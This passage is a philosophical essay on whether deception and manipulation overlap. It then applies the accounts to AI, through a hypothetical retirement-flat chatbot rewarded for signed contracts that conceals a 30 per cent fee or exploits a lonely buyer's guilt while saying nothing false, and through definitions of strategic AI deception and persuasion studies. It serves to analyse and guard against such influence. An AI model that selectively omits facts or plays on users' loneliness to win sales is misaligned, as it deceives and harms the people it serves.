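Defenders of autonomy can reply that false beliefs make people worse at achieving ends they have chosen for themselves, even if their values and reasoning are intact. This is plausibly a loss of some kind of autonomy. Defenders can also accept that autonomous people would welcome some manipulation from a lover, but deny that such manipulation is wrong.

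Martin and Strudler deny that a choice is autonomous just because the person making it sees it as justified. They propose that the more seriously people are mistaken about the facts of a choice, the less it expresses their autonomy, unless the mistake was their own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus may have been wrong about reaching India, but he knew he was taking a risk, so his decision to sail was still his own. Cordelia's case was different because Johannes worked hard to win her trust. By trusting him, she let him decide what she would believe about him, and he used this to mislead her.

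But they do not think all deception violates autonomy. The husband at the airport has no complaint, because you acted for his sake and he could enjoy the surprise only if you deceived him. They also agree with Buss that seduction can be fine. Their happier example is Shakespeare's Beatrice and Benedick, who pretend to despise love and each other until their friends trick them into admitting the truth.

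This is a good reply to Buss about deception, but it does not extend to open manipulation. The recovering alcoholic made no factual error about her rival or the drink. Martin and Strudler mention that seducers can exploit people's weaknesses without deceiving them, which they compare to offering alcohol to a struggling alcoholic. They call such exploitation an attack on autonomy too, but their principle about factual error can't explain why. A better explanation is that the rival got the recovering alcoholic to act against her settled judgement, as the supermarket did with Maria.

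Greenspan has a broader idea of what violates someone's autonomy. Suppose an administrator gets approval for his plans by catching you just before a class and talking with such agitation that you become agitated too. After a while you recognise the tactic and stop agreeing to anything on the spot. Greenspan thinks he still violates your autonomy, because he distracts you as you deliberate, even if you have enough self-control to dismiss the distraction. This view would cover open pressure as well as deception, and it gives Buss's opponents an answer about people who remain able to choose. But it also separates autonomy from the will, since you did exactly what you wanted when you refused to answer him before class.

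## Whether every deception manipulates

Guilt trips, nagging and open temptation suggest that people can manipulate without deceiving. Whether people can deceive without manipulating is a separate question that depends on other cases, such as the grumpy man's lie to the passerby.

### Accounts that make lies manipulative

On Noggle's 1996 account, all intentional deception is manipulation, because the deceiver tries to make someone's beliefs fall short of the ideal of truth. Cohen finds this reasoning forceful and says he knew of nobody who had tried to refute it directly. Claudia Mills, whose account resembles Noggle's, thought the two wrongs were so alike that she wrote, "If lying is wrong, so is manipulation."

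Cohen says Barnhill's account also implies that every deception manipulates, but her condition about self-interest may exempt some lies told out of kindness. Suppose you tell a nervous friend, just before he gives a speech, that he looks perfectly calm. He now believes something false, but false beliefs of this sort typically help people. By Barnhill's definition, you may have deceived him without manipulating him.

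Krstić and Saville also conclude that deception is a kind of manipulation, but they start with victims who are uncertain. Suppose a poker player knows that his opponent half suspects him of bluffing. He tells her truthfully that he has a strong hand, expecting her to disbelieve him and keep betting. He deceives her by managing how she responds to a true premise rather than by giving her a false one, and Krstić and Saville would call this manipulation. They write, in a line Cohen quotes, that "purposeful covert manipulations constitute deception", while manipulations that are not covert are just manipulations.

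That line seems too broad as a definition of deception. The person at the photocopier who says "because I have to make some copies" influences someone covertly without causing a false belief. This doesn't matter here, since all deception could be covert manipulation even if some covert manipulation isn't deception. A bigger problem is that the argument works best when the victim has doubts for the deceiver to manage. The passerby had no reason to doubt the grumpy man, who only had to say two words.

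Goodin's definition allows for deception that isn't manipulation, because it also requires the influence to go against the target's putative will. The husband whose friend tricks him into going to the airport, for example, is glad to find his wife there. The grumpy lie is harder to classify. If the passerby would otherwise have asked for directions and followed them, the lie changed what he did, and Goodin could call it manipulation. Arguably, the passerby, like most people, also wanted not to be misled. But if that wish counts as part of a person's will, almost every deception goes against the target's will, and Goodin's second requirement excludes almost nothing.

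### Honest mistakes and lies told for pleasure

Cohen gives three counterexamples to the claim that all deception is manipulation. The simplest relies on the view, which Jonathan Adler and others hold, that people can deceive unintentionally. Suppose a weather forecaster misreads a chart and tells listeners that it will stay dry. If she deceived them, she did so without manipulating them. Even Klenk, who thinks people can manipulate through negligence, could agree, since the forecaster was trying to give her listeners good reasons.

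On the traditional analysis, the forecaster didn't deceive anyone, because she didn't intend to. Alfred Mele argues from dictionary definitions that misleading people unintentionally should count as deceiving them, an argument Krstić discusses in his functional analysis of human deception. But even if Mele is right, the forecaster isn't a counterexample to Noggle's account, which implies only that *intentional* deception is manipulation.

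Cohen's second counterexample is Larry, who lies about almost anything, whether or not he gains by it. He loves answering questions with beautiful made-up stories. He knows the stories are believable but doesn't care how they affect his listeners. Cohen describes him as the opposite of Frankfurt's bullshitter, who cares about the effect of his words but not about their truth. Cohen concludes that Larry deceives without manipulating, because manipulation requires an intention to influence someone.

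Larry is an example of deception without manipulation only if someone can deceive without aiming to cause a false belief, because he foresees that people will believe him but doesn't aim at it. Cohen thinks it is enough that Larry knowingly tells falsehoods to unsuspecting people in a situation where they can expect the truth. That is a reasonable use of the word "deception", but a defender of Noggle can again reply that Noggle's account was only about people who *try* to cause false beliefs.

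It is also hard to imagine Larry having no interest in his audience. If part of his pleasure comes from people believing him, he does intend to influence them. Cohen anticipates the objection that any such liar must have at least an indirect intention to influence others. He answers that nearly everything we do refers indirectly to other people, so an intention this slight can't be enough for manipulation.

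### The grumpy lie

The grumpy man is a better test than Larry, because he wants the passerby to believe him. (Cohen admits that "No clue!" could just mean "Get lost!", but he intends the case in which it is a lie.)

Cohen starts from the metaphors people use for manipulation, such as pushing buttons, pulling levers and working a puppet. They suggest that manipulators get inside other people's minds, pay attention to how those minds work, and give their targets a part in some scheme. The grumpy man does none of this. He needs no insight into the passerby, because a plain "no" misleads anyone who understands the language and trusts the speaker. He has no use for the passerby and wants him to go away. Cohen thinks a crude lie can be closer to coercion than to manipulation, and compares it to physically turning someone's head so that they can't see something.

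These differences show that the lie is unlike typical manipulation, but it could still be manipulation, just as a penguin is an atypical bird. Cohen's argument works only if manipulation requires the features that the lie lacks, and some clearer cases of manipulation lack some of them too. The callers in Whitfield's example, who falsely tell voters that their polling places have closed, could use a recorded message and know nothing about any voter's personality. They do have a scheme, which may be what matters, but the grumpy man also had a very small one, since he chose an answer that would end the conversation.

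Cohen says his argument concerns the process of influence, not its goal. Suppose, though, that the man at the crossing wants the last loaf of bread at the market and tells the passerby, "The market is closed today." This lie is as crude as the original one and takes no more insight, but it seems more manipulative. Cohen could say that the passerby now has a role in the man's plan. But that role is only to go away, which the grumpy man also wanted. If the bread lie is manipulative and the grumpy lie is not, the difference appears to come from the goal.

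We may also not think of the word "manipulation" simply because a more exact word is available. We don't usually call the squares on a chessboard rectangles, though they are. In his 2025 book, Cohen says that if we had only cases like the grumpy lie, we would never have needed the idea of manipulation, because we could already call them lies. This may be true, but it also explains why we would not call the grumpy lie manipulation even if it were.

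Marcia Baron's account of manipulativeness as a vice gives Cohen's conclusion some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes it as going too far in trying to influence others, and contrasts it with the opposite vice of withholding helpful advice. The grumpy man could easily have helped a stranger but couldn't be bothered, so his fault looks more like the second vice. Baron's idea isn't a complete test, however, because people who keep offering good arguments after being asked to stop also go too far without manipulating anyone.

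The grumpy lie is probably a borderline case. Cohen himself says that his argument is strongly suggestive but not a decisive proof.

### How far the concepts overlap

Cohen concludes that deception and manipulation overlap only partly. The guilt trip and the rival in "Off the Wagon" are good evidence that some manipulation isn't deception. The evidence that some deception isn't manipulation is weaker, because it depends on the grumpy lie or on disputed definitions of deception. Calling the grumpy lie manipulation broadens the word a little, but a definition that excludes guilt trips loses some of the clearest examples. Krstić and Saville's view that deception is one kind of manipulation is therefore defensible.

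The choice between these views makes little moral difference in the grumpy man's case, since we can explain what is wrong with lying to a stranger without mentioning manipulation. Cohen points out one way it could matter elsewhere. Todd Long has argued that people are still responsible for what they do when they act on false information, but not when someone else controls their psychological mechanisms. If it were important to leave a person responsible for a decision, it might be permissible to deceive them but not to manipulate them.

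Cohen also suggests that misleading people with truths is a better model of manipulation than lying. A liar can rely on the plain meaning of the words, but someone who misleads with truths has to work out what the listener will infer. On this view, Mary manipulated John more by telling him about Valentino's illness than she would have by answering "No". Clea Rees had already argued that misleading is worse than lying because it betrays a wider kind of trust, and Cohen thinks the added manipulation may be another reason it is worse.

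### A definition in two parts, or no definition

If some manipulation works by deception and some by pressure, perhaps manipulation is simply one or the other. Rudinow began with a definition of this kind, in which manipulators try to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a weakness that supposedly makes the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and weakness.

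By this definition the grumpy man is a manipulator, because he used a lie to make the passerby leave. Larry isn't, because he doesn't care what his listeners do. A grandfather who exaggerates his war record just so that his grandchildren will think he was brave isn't one either. So Rudinow's definition lists deception as a method of manipulation but doesn't make every deception manipulative.

Cohen's "Salami" case is a problem for the definition. Gabby doesn't mind whether she chooses A or D, but Daphne would benefit greatly from D. Daphne persuades her to choose B, waits until C seems a natural next step, and then argues for D. Her arguments are reasonable at every stage, and Gabby never notices the plan. Cohen thinks Daphne manipulated her. Yet Gabby need not have acquired a false belief, and getting used to one's last choice is hardly a weakness. We could add hidden long-term plans to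 the definition, but adding an item for every counterexample doesn't explain much about manipulation.

Felicia Ackerman held that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that several features count towards its use but none is necessary or sufficient. These features include deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses.

Cohen's 2025 book adds a metaphor to this idea. He says that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". The metaphor fits better the more the influencer intends to operate someone this way, gets into their head, exploits their vulnerabilities, hides what is going on, has unwanted effects on them, and departs from what we would expect in the situation.

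The grumpy lie seems to have the last three features to some degree. The passerby didn't know he was hearing a lie, it left him slightly worse off, and strangers usually answer such questions truthfully. The mother's guilt trip isn't hidden from her daughter, but it gets into the daughter's head and exploits her sense of guilt. This fits Cohen's view that the guilt trip is a much clearer case of manipulation. But he now thinks there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence, so he can say that the grumpy lie is far from the clearest cases, but less easily conclude, as he did earlier, that it isn't manipulation at all.

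One could object that the metaphor is really a definition, since an influence would have to fit it to be manipulation. Cohen can answer that an influence can fit a metaphor more or less closely, and that nobody could judge the fit without already having some understanding of manipulation.

Cohen supports this with two cases in which a small change of context makes an innocent remark manipulative. David, hoping that Dina will bring a friend he likes to a party, truthfully tells her that it would be a good place for her to network. Cohen thinks David manipulated Dina if he sought her out knowing that she was interested in him, but not if she had asked for his advice. He points out that nothing in Gorin's definition implies that it matters who started the conversation. But Rudinow might explain the difference without abandoning definitions, because David may be playing on Dina's hopes when he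 seeks her out.

In practice, people can often do without a definition of manipulation. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that, for many purposes in applied ethics, we should find out which feature of an influence led someone to call it manipulation, and ask whether that feature is a problem. The passerby in the grumpy man example could then object to the lie without deciding whether it was manipulation.

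### What ordinary speakers call manipulation

Cohen suspects that most people who hear about the grumpy man don't think of manipulation. Psychologists could test this. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) calls for more research on the ordinary concept of manipulation, and describes the studies by Osman and Bechlivanidis as the only ones that explicitly address it. It also argues that popular opinion can't entirely determine what manipulation is, since people might come to regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion.

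In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 people of 46 nationalities described and rated a personal experience in which they suspected unconscious manipulation. In the three studies in *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, the first of which had 222 participants, people rated how far various real-world contexts involved manipulation without awareness. Because the questions were specifically about manipulation outside awareness, the answers can't show whether people think manipulation *has* to be hidden.

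In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) also asked about more obvious methods. They had 164 people in the UK imagine someone trying to get them to do something they were reluctant to do, such as hand over money or steal from their employer. The participants rated 40 techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated how hidden the speaker's intentions would be, with 7 as the most hidden. The table gives some of the average ratings.

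| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Obvious (1) to hidden (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting logical reasons | 1.92 | 3.54 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 5.06 |
| Compliments, praise or flattery | 3.64 | 4.13 |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 2.34 |
| Eliciting guilt | 4.49 | 3.13 |
| Peer pressure | 4.87 | 2.66 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 1.71 |

When Muir and colleagues grouped people's ratings statistically, guilt, peer pressure and making someone feel indebted fell into a "manipulative-coercive" group with threats. People found the techniques in this group more harmful than the persuasive ones. They also found them more obvious, although Muir and colleagues had predicted that people would see the most hidden techniques as manipulative or coercive. This is some evidence against the view that manipulation must be covert.

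The scale makes the results harder to interpret, because it assumes that manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. An average near 4 could mean that most people called a technique manipulation, or that some called it persuasion and others coercion. The first explanation is more likely for guilt, since its ratings had a fairly small spread (a standard deviation of 1.10). The ratings for persistence were much more scattered (1.97), which fits the suspicion that people disagree about whether nagging is manipulative or just annoying.

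The study is weaker evidence about deception. Participants saw dictionary definitions of persuasion, manipulation and coercion, which may have shaped their answers. Some of those who rated guilt may have imagined a speaker who was faking hurt feelings. Plain lying was not one of the 40 techniques, so we can't infer from the ratings what people would say about the grumpy man. A more direct test would give people his story and the mother's, make clear that the daughter isn't fooled, and ask about each story whether anyone deceived or manipulated anyone.

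## Persuasive machines that say nothing false

The grumpy man who lied and the mother who used a guilt trip both meant to influence someone. A chatbot can influence people in similar ways, perhaps without intending anything. Its developers could in principle stop it from lying by blocking every false sentence. The result would be a truthful persuasive machine, an AI system that influences people while making only true statements. It could still use true statements to mislead people or make them feel guilty.

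### Four ways to sell a flat

Walter is seventy-nine, lives alone and has decided to stay in his house. He is talking to a chatbot run by a company that sells retirement flats. The company trained the chatbot by rewarding it whenever someone who had planned to stay at home signed a contract instead. A separate program deletes any sentence that isn't true. Under the contract, the company keeps 30 per cent of the flat's sale price when a resident leaves or dies, which puts many people off. The company's website mentions this fee, but Walter hasn't seen it.

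In the *selective* version of the example, the chatbot predicts which facts will most influence Walter to sign, and mentions only those. It tells him about the gardens, the lunch club and the nurse on call, but not about the fee, so he assumes there isn't one.

The *disclosing* version gives him the same facts, but first tells him that the company trained it to get people to sign and that it leaves out whatever might put them off.

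The *emotional* version tells Walter about the fee and its training. It also reminds him that, as he mentioned earlier, his only visitor since March has been his daughter, who drives two hours each way. It adds that it is bringing this up because lonely or guilty people are more likely to sign. Walter still thinks he would be better off at home, but he signs late one evening when the house is quiet.

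The *complete* version gives Walter a fair comparison of moving and staying, including the fee, the price of home care and the complaints of former residents. He thinks it over for a month and sensibly decides to move. The chatbot gave him the comparison only because customers like him sign more often after seeing one, and it would have used a jingle instead if that had worked better.

### Whether each version deceives or manipulates

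Most definitions of manipulation depend on what the influencer intends, so we will assume for now that the chatbot has the aims of a human sales agent who earns a commission on each contract.

On the wide definition, the selective chatbot deceives Walter if it leaves out the fee to keep him believing there isn't one. Cohen's narrower definition requires it to communicate a falsehood. Its silence does this if buyers can expect a seller to mention such a large fee, and they probably can. A cleverer chatbot could mention the fee once, accurately, and then talk about the gardens for an hour. Cohen's definition would not count this as deception, and the wide definition would do so only if Walter ended up with a false belief, perhaps about whether the flat was good value.

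The selective version easily counts as manipulation on the other accounts. Like Noggle's charity, which doesn't mention its overheads, the chatbot keeps a relevant fact out of Walter's deliberations. Gorin and Klenk can point out that it chooses facts for their predicted effect, whether or not they are the ones he needs. And if knowing about the fee would have kept him at home, the chatbot led him away from what he values on reflection.

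The disclosing version is harder to classify. Walter knows he is hearing a one-sided case, so the chatbot's silence no longer implies there is no fee. If he remains aware that there may be drawbacks, the chatbot withholds information from him but doesn't deceive him. But people often read a warning and then forget it. If the chatbot counts on this and Walter goes on assuming there is no fee, it has still deceived him in the wide sense.

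It is also unclear whether the disclosing chatbot's influence is covert, as *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* requires of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* asks whether the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way the system produced the message has to stay hidden. Walter knows the intended outcome, but he doesn't know why the chatbot predicted that the lunch club would appeal to him. The same article argues that defining manipulation as hidden shifts some of the burden of fighting it onto the victims, since an influence stops being manipulation once it is no longer hidden. Under that definition, the company could avoid the charge of manipulation by adding a short notice. For Gorin and Klenk, the notice makes no difference, because the chatbot still selects its facts in the same way.

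The emotional version doesn't deceive Walter if he knows he is talking to a program. It might if he has come to think of the program as a friend. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses this kind of belief. Loneliness is a good reason to move somewhere with a lunch club, so if the reminder only made Walter give his loneliness the weight it deserves, Noggle could call it counselling. But Walter signed against his own judgement, and Noggle counts getting someone to do that as manipulation.

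According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share. A worried friend could therefore tell Walter that he seems lonely, but a machine without emotions could not. This restriction seems too strict, since it would also stop a health chatbot from encouraging a smoker to think about how frightened her children are.

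The complete version leaves Walter with accurate beliefs and a sensible decision. It might deceive him about its motives if it posed as an impartial adviser, but if he knows that the company trained it to sell, Noggle can identify no fault. Gorin and Klenk would still call it manipulation, because the chatbot was fair only to get a signature.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) gives a reason to take that verdict seriously. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. In Othello's case, the injustice was Iago's reckless scheming. A comparable injustice is hard to find in the complete version, because Walter received every reason he could have asked for. Walter has little to complain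 about, but a regulator might reasonably worry about the chatbot's readiness to use a jingle, since future customers may be more responsive to jingles.

| Account | Selective | Disclosing | Emotional | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, wide definition | Yes, it means him to go on believing there is no fee | Only if he still believes this, as intended | No, he believes nothing false | No, he knows its purpose |
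| Deception, Cohen's definition | Yes, if buyers can expect sellers to mention such a fee | No, its silence no longer implies that there is no fee | No, it communicates nothing false | No, it communicates nothing false |
| Rational standards (Noggle) | Manipulation, it keeps back a relevant fact | Manipulation, though he knows that facts are missing | Manipulation, he acts against his own judgement | Not manipulation, he judges and chooses well |
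| Reason-tracking and negligence (Gorin, Klenk) | Manipulation, predicted effect selects the facts | Manipulation, for the same reason | Manipulation, it uses loneliness because that works | Manipulation, it is fair only because that works |
| Will: what he would otherwise have decided | Against it | Against it | Against it | Against it |
| Will: what he values on reflection | Against it, if the fee would have put him off | Against it, if the fee would have put him off | Against it, he would rather stay at home | Not against it |

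A rule against false statements would allow all four versions, while a rule against deception would prohibit the selective one and perhaps the disclosing one. The emotional version shows that a machine could follow both rules and still get people to act against their own judgement.

### When nobody meant to hide the fee

Now suppose nobody at the company thought of hiding the fee. The developers rewarded the chatbot for signed contracts, and over thousands of conversations it stopped mentioning the fee because customers who heard about it signed less often. The traditional definition of deception requires an intention, as do Noggle's, Whitfield's and Renzo's accounts of manipulation.

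In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) considers three places to look for the missing intention and finds problems with each. The company might have it, but philosophers disagree about whether groups have intentions, and companies control their public statements too carefully for us to infer much from them. Individual employees might have it, but sometimes none of them could have foreseen what they produced together. The algorithm might have it, but this is highly controversial.

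One response is that nobody manipulated Walter. He misunderstood an incomplete description, much as Othello might have misunderstood a handkerchief that a maid had left in the wrong room. A case from Graff's discussion of social media supports keeping the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Alice scrolls through photos of her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her own evenings at home. Her friend Brandon, who knows nothing about this, happens to message her just then to invite her to a concert. Her state of mind may keep her from deciding well, but it would be strange to say that Brandon manipulated her.

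The trouble with this response is that Walter's situation is the same whether or not anyone intended it. Klenk argues that if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's beliefs would be just as flawed. Klenk concludes that technology can leave people manipulated even if it has no intentions.

A less strict response is to use the word "manipulate" loosely. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm for the idea that we might speak *as if* generative AI manipulates. This would be harmless, like saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, but we would still need to know when this way of speaking is apt.

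Pepp and colleagues offer a stricter replacement for intention in their 2022 paper "Manipulative Machines", which Graff quotes. They propose that something a person or machine does is manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to influence people in that way. Brandon would have sent the same message if Alice had been content, so he doesn't manipulate her. In Graff's main version of the story, Alice sees an advertisement for concert tickets instead. The site showed it to her then because its algorithm had learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing party photos, so the advertisement can count as manipulation. The chatbot's silence about the fee can also count, because it became a habit by producing contracts.

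Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* illustrates the need for a condition of this kind with the example of Daniel, who suddenly longs to get drunk and relive the early days of a past relationship. Another person has set off this desire in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but has not manipulated him.

Their condition can't be a complete definition of manipulation, because an honest doctor who chooses explanations partly because they tend to convince patients also meets it. So does the complete version of Walter's chatbot. The condition explains how a machine could manipulate without an intention, but we need another account to explain what is wrong with the influence.

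Graff thinks the proposal is on the right track but objects that it is often impossible to explain what a complex learning algorithm does. This seems to be a problem of getting evidence. The company could train a second chatbot without rewarding it for contracts and see whether it mentions the fee.

The deception criterion can apply without intentions in much the same way. On Krstić's functional view of deception, the chatbot deceived Walter if training reinforced its silence about the fee because customers who were misled signed. If training reinforced the silence because the fee was complicated and long explanations of any kind made customers give up, the silence had a different function and wasn't deceptive.

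### Tracing it to the designer

One could also say that the company manipulated Walter and the chatbot was its tool. This description clearly fits a scammer who uses a language model to write fraudulent messages, and it fits Walter's case if the developers meant the chatbot to hide the fee. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* describes a case it fits less well, in which a website owner runs an automated test of several page designs and keeps the one that sells most. That design may be a "dark pattern", meaning that it tricks users or wears them down, even though the owner never chose to trick anyone.

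The company's position changes once it learns what the chatbot is doing. Suppose a customer's family complains about the fee, and the managers read the transcripts and keep the chatbot running because sales are good. They now rely on an omission they may not have planned. But by then the chatbot has persuaded Walter and many others, and the managers' later knowledge can't explain what was wrong with those conversations.

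Klenk responds by dropping the requirement of intention. He argued earlier that newsfeed algorithms manipulate users because they don't aim to reveal users' reasons to them. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, he says we can understand such an aim as a function. The "watch next video" button has the function of keeping people watching, and it is manipulative unless it also has the function of revealing reasons. On this view, Walter's chatbot manipulates him whatever its developers intended.

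Klenk suggests detecting such manipulation by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference is a sign of manipulation. This test would catch the selective chatbot, since a system that aimed to inform Walter would have mentioned the fee. But it would miss the complete version, which tells him exactly what such a system would. Anyone who agrees with Klenk that the complete version is manipulative has to look at how the company trained the chatbot as well as what the chatbot wrote.

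We can't reliably recognise manipulation from the text alone. The sentence "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder.

Klenk admits that his view might make all generative AI manipulative. A language model that simply predicts text isn't guided by whether its words reveal reasons, even when it is explaining long division to a child. "Negligence" also means something different when he applies it to machines. Calling a person negligent criticizes them for not caring about something they should have cared about. A machine may be unable to care about anything, in which case the word only describes how the system works.

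### What Walter would think with all the facts and enough time

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines both terms by their effects on people. His definitions compare what people come to believe or choose with what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have received all the relevant publicly available information and had enough time to think it over. He doesn't assume that they then reason well.

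A statement is deceptive, in Tarsney's sense, if it tends to move people's beliefs about a question further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose Walter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the company keeps part of the resale price, but would be 99 per cent sure of it if he had seen everything. A message that tends to lower his estimate to 10 per cent is deceptive, even if it mentions only the gardens. A message can also be deceptive by moving his estimate too far in the right direction. If he puts his chance of needing nursing care at 50 per cent and would settle on 60, a message that raises his estimate to 90 leaves him 30 points off instead of 10. For questions with several possible answers, Tarsney suggests using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence.

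A statement is manipulative if it tends to lead people to make worse choices. In the simplest case, it leads someone to pick an option that they would consider worse, under semi-ideal conditions, than the one they would have picked if left alone. The test is which choice they would then endorse for themselves as they actually are. For example, a fully informed Walter might advise the real Walter to see a solicitor before signing, even though the fully informed Walter would not need one.

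These definitions don't depend on whether statements are true or on what, if anything, the machine intends. Tarsney argues that a machine that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He also wants to hold AI to stricter standards than people, because it can tailor messages to millions of people at once and they may come to trust it far more than they trust other people. He says he relies so completely on his navigation app that it could easily steer him past particular billboards.

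Tarsney doesn't think truthfulness is enough. Owain Evans and colleagues suggested that if an AI system avoids careless falsehoods, users can protect themselves by asking questions such as whether they would change their minds after researching the topic for a day. Tarsney replies that people often can't ask, or don't think to, and that a capable system might discourage such questions or answer them misleadingly. If Walter asked whether he would regret moving, the chatbot could truthfully reply that most residents say they are happy.

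Most of the versions are easy to classify under Tarsney's definitions. The selective chatbot's messages are deceptive, and they are also manipulative if Walter would have rejected the contract under semi-ideal conditions. Whether the disclosing version is deceptive or manipulative depends on how the warning affects people's beliefs and choices. The emotional version is manipulative but not deceptive, and Tarsney says that manipulation does not have to be covert. The complete version is neither deceptive nor manipulative, because he judges influence by its outcome.

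Other definitions of AI manipulation differ on these points. Micah Carroll and colleagues say that a system manipulates when it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. This definition seems to exclude the emotional version. Zachary Kenton and colleagues count a person's response as manipulated if it benefits the AI system and comes from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure, but Tarsney points out that it is hard to say what benefits a machine.

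Tarsney's account is close to the will-based accounts and shares one of their problems. If Walter would have endorsed moving under semi-ideal conditions, then on his account the chatbot could shame him into it without manipulating him. Semi-ideal conditions also include only public information. Suppose the company has secretly decided to double its service charges next year. Concealing this need not be deceptive by Tarsney's definition, because Walter would not learn of it under semi-ideal conditions either.

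People who reason badly pose another difficulty for Tarsney's definition. Someone might become more convinced of a conspiracy theory the longer they studied the records, and a true statement that talked them out of it would be deceptive in Tarsney's sense. He still accepts a standard that depends on what people would themselves endorse, because the alternative seems worse to him. If AI systems had to promote objectively justified beliefs, they might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to keep people reasonably confident that vaccines are safe.

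In principle, we could test a chatbot by comparing people's views at the start, after talking to it, and after a long period of informed reflection. Tarsney thinks this would take too much work for every system. He proposes "defensive systems", AI programs that add context to what other programs write, and rules requiring AI-generated text to come with the exact model, the prompt and the full original output. These measures could help Walter in the selective version by revealing the fee. They would do little in the emotional version, since he already knows everything they could reveal. A compulsory week's wait before signing might help him more.

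### Looking inside the machine

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's don't separate deception from error. Suppose forum posts have led a language model to represent it as true that there is a seahorse emoji. If the model tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a post, it moves the user away from what they would believe under semi-ideal conditions, but it has only made a mistake. Thormann grants that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not strategic deception. Tarsney could add that a false belief can do harm even when it comes from a mistake.

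Thormann's alternative avoids asking whether machines have real beliefs and desires by using simpler states. Together, these states lead the system to do what would bring about the "desired" result if its "belief" were true. The system must also be able to combine them in different ways. A table doesn't qualify, but a thermostat does, though only for "beliefs" and "desires" about temperature. A system strategically deceives people if it causes a false belief, or prevents a true one, because it "desires" this result and "believes" that its behaviour will achieve it. It must also represent the truth correctly itself.

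On this definition, two chatbots could send Walter identical messages and only one of them would be a strategic deceiver. The deceiver keeps track of what he believes about the fee and chooses its words so that he won't find out about it, while the other has only learned that conversations about gardens lead to signed contracts. Thormann thinks the strategic deceiver is more dangerous because it can adapt to each person. If Walter started asking about resale prices, it would probably be better at deflecting his questions.

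Because preventing a true belief is enough under the definition, the disclosing chatbot would be a strategic deceiver if it deliberately kept Walter from learning about the fee, even though it had warned him that it was leaving things out.

*A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) uses the term "epistemic betrayal" without referring to mental states. The term applies when a system selects and manages misleading outputs, people depend on it for knowledge, and more transparent alternatives are available. The selective chatbot fits this description if Walter relies on it, because it could have mentioned the fee. The emotional chatbot doesn't, because it misleads nobody.

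Graff's own proposal applies to the emotional chatbot whether or not it manipulates. Graff holds that online influence is wrong if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, unless other considerations outweigh that wrong. Autonomy here includes acting for reasons that fit one's broader commitments and plans, which Walter did not do when he signed on a lonely evening. Graff writes about social media, but the company that trained the chatbot could also have foreseen that rewarding it for contracts would sometimes lead to sales like this one. The same risk may explain why the complete version is still troubling, since the company took that risk with every customer, including those the chatbot happened to treat fairly.

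## How studies and rules draw the line for AI

Researchers have tested how strongly chatbots influence people in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then state their opinion again. The difference shows how much the conversation changed their opinion, but not whether the chatbot manipulated them. Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules against manipulation, so they have had to decide what counts as manipulation.

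### What a change of opinion shows

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least.

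The score measures how far a chatbot shifts people's views, so it does not rank chatbots by how manipulative they are. Suppose two chatbots each move voters ten points towards supporting a new tax. One corrects a common error about who would pay it, and the other tells voters that people like them always let their neighbours down. Both get the same score. A third chatbot that tries the same guilt trip and fails would score zero, although on Noggle's 1996 account it would still have acted manipulatively if it meant to cause undeserved guilt.

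To detect manipulation, researchers have to measure more than the size of the effect, and what they should measure depends on which account of manipulation they use. If manipulation requires deception, they should look for false beliefs, which they can roughly estimate by counting false statements. If it has to be covert, they need to know whether people understood what the chatbot was trying to do. Under a rational-standards account, they need evidence that people's reasoning or emotions got worse. Under a will-based account, they need evidence that people would reject the change on reflection.

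Researchers who study AI persuasion don't agree on a definition either. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat deception as one form of manipulation and exploiting people's biases as another. Under this wider definition, a chatbot that shames voters without misleading them is manipulating them. Simon's definitions don't cover this chatbot, because it doesn't deceive voters or give them a good reason.

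### More claims, fewer of them accurate

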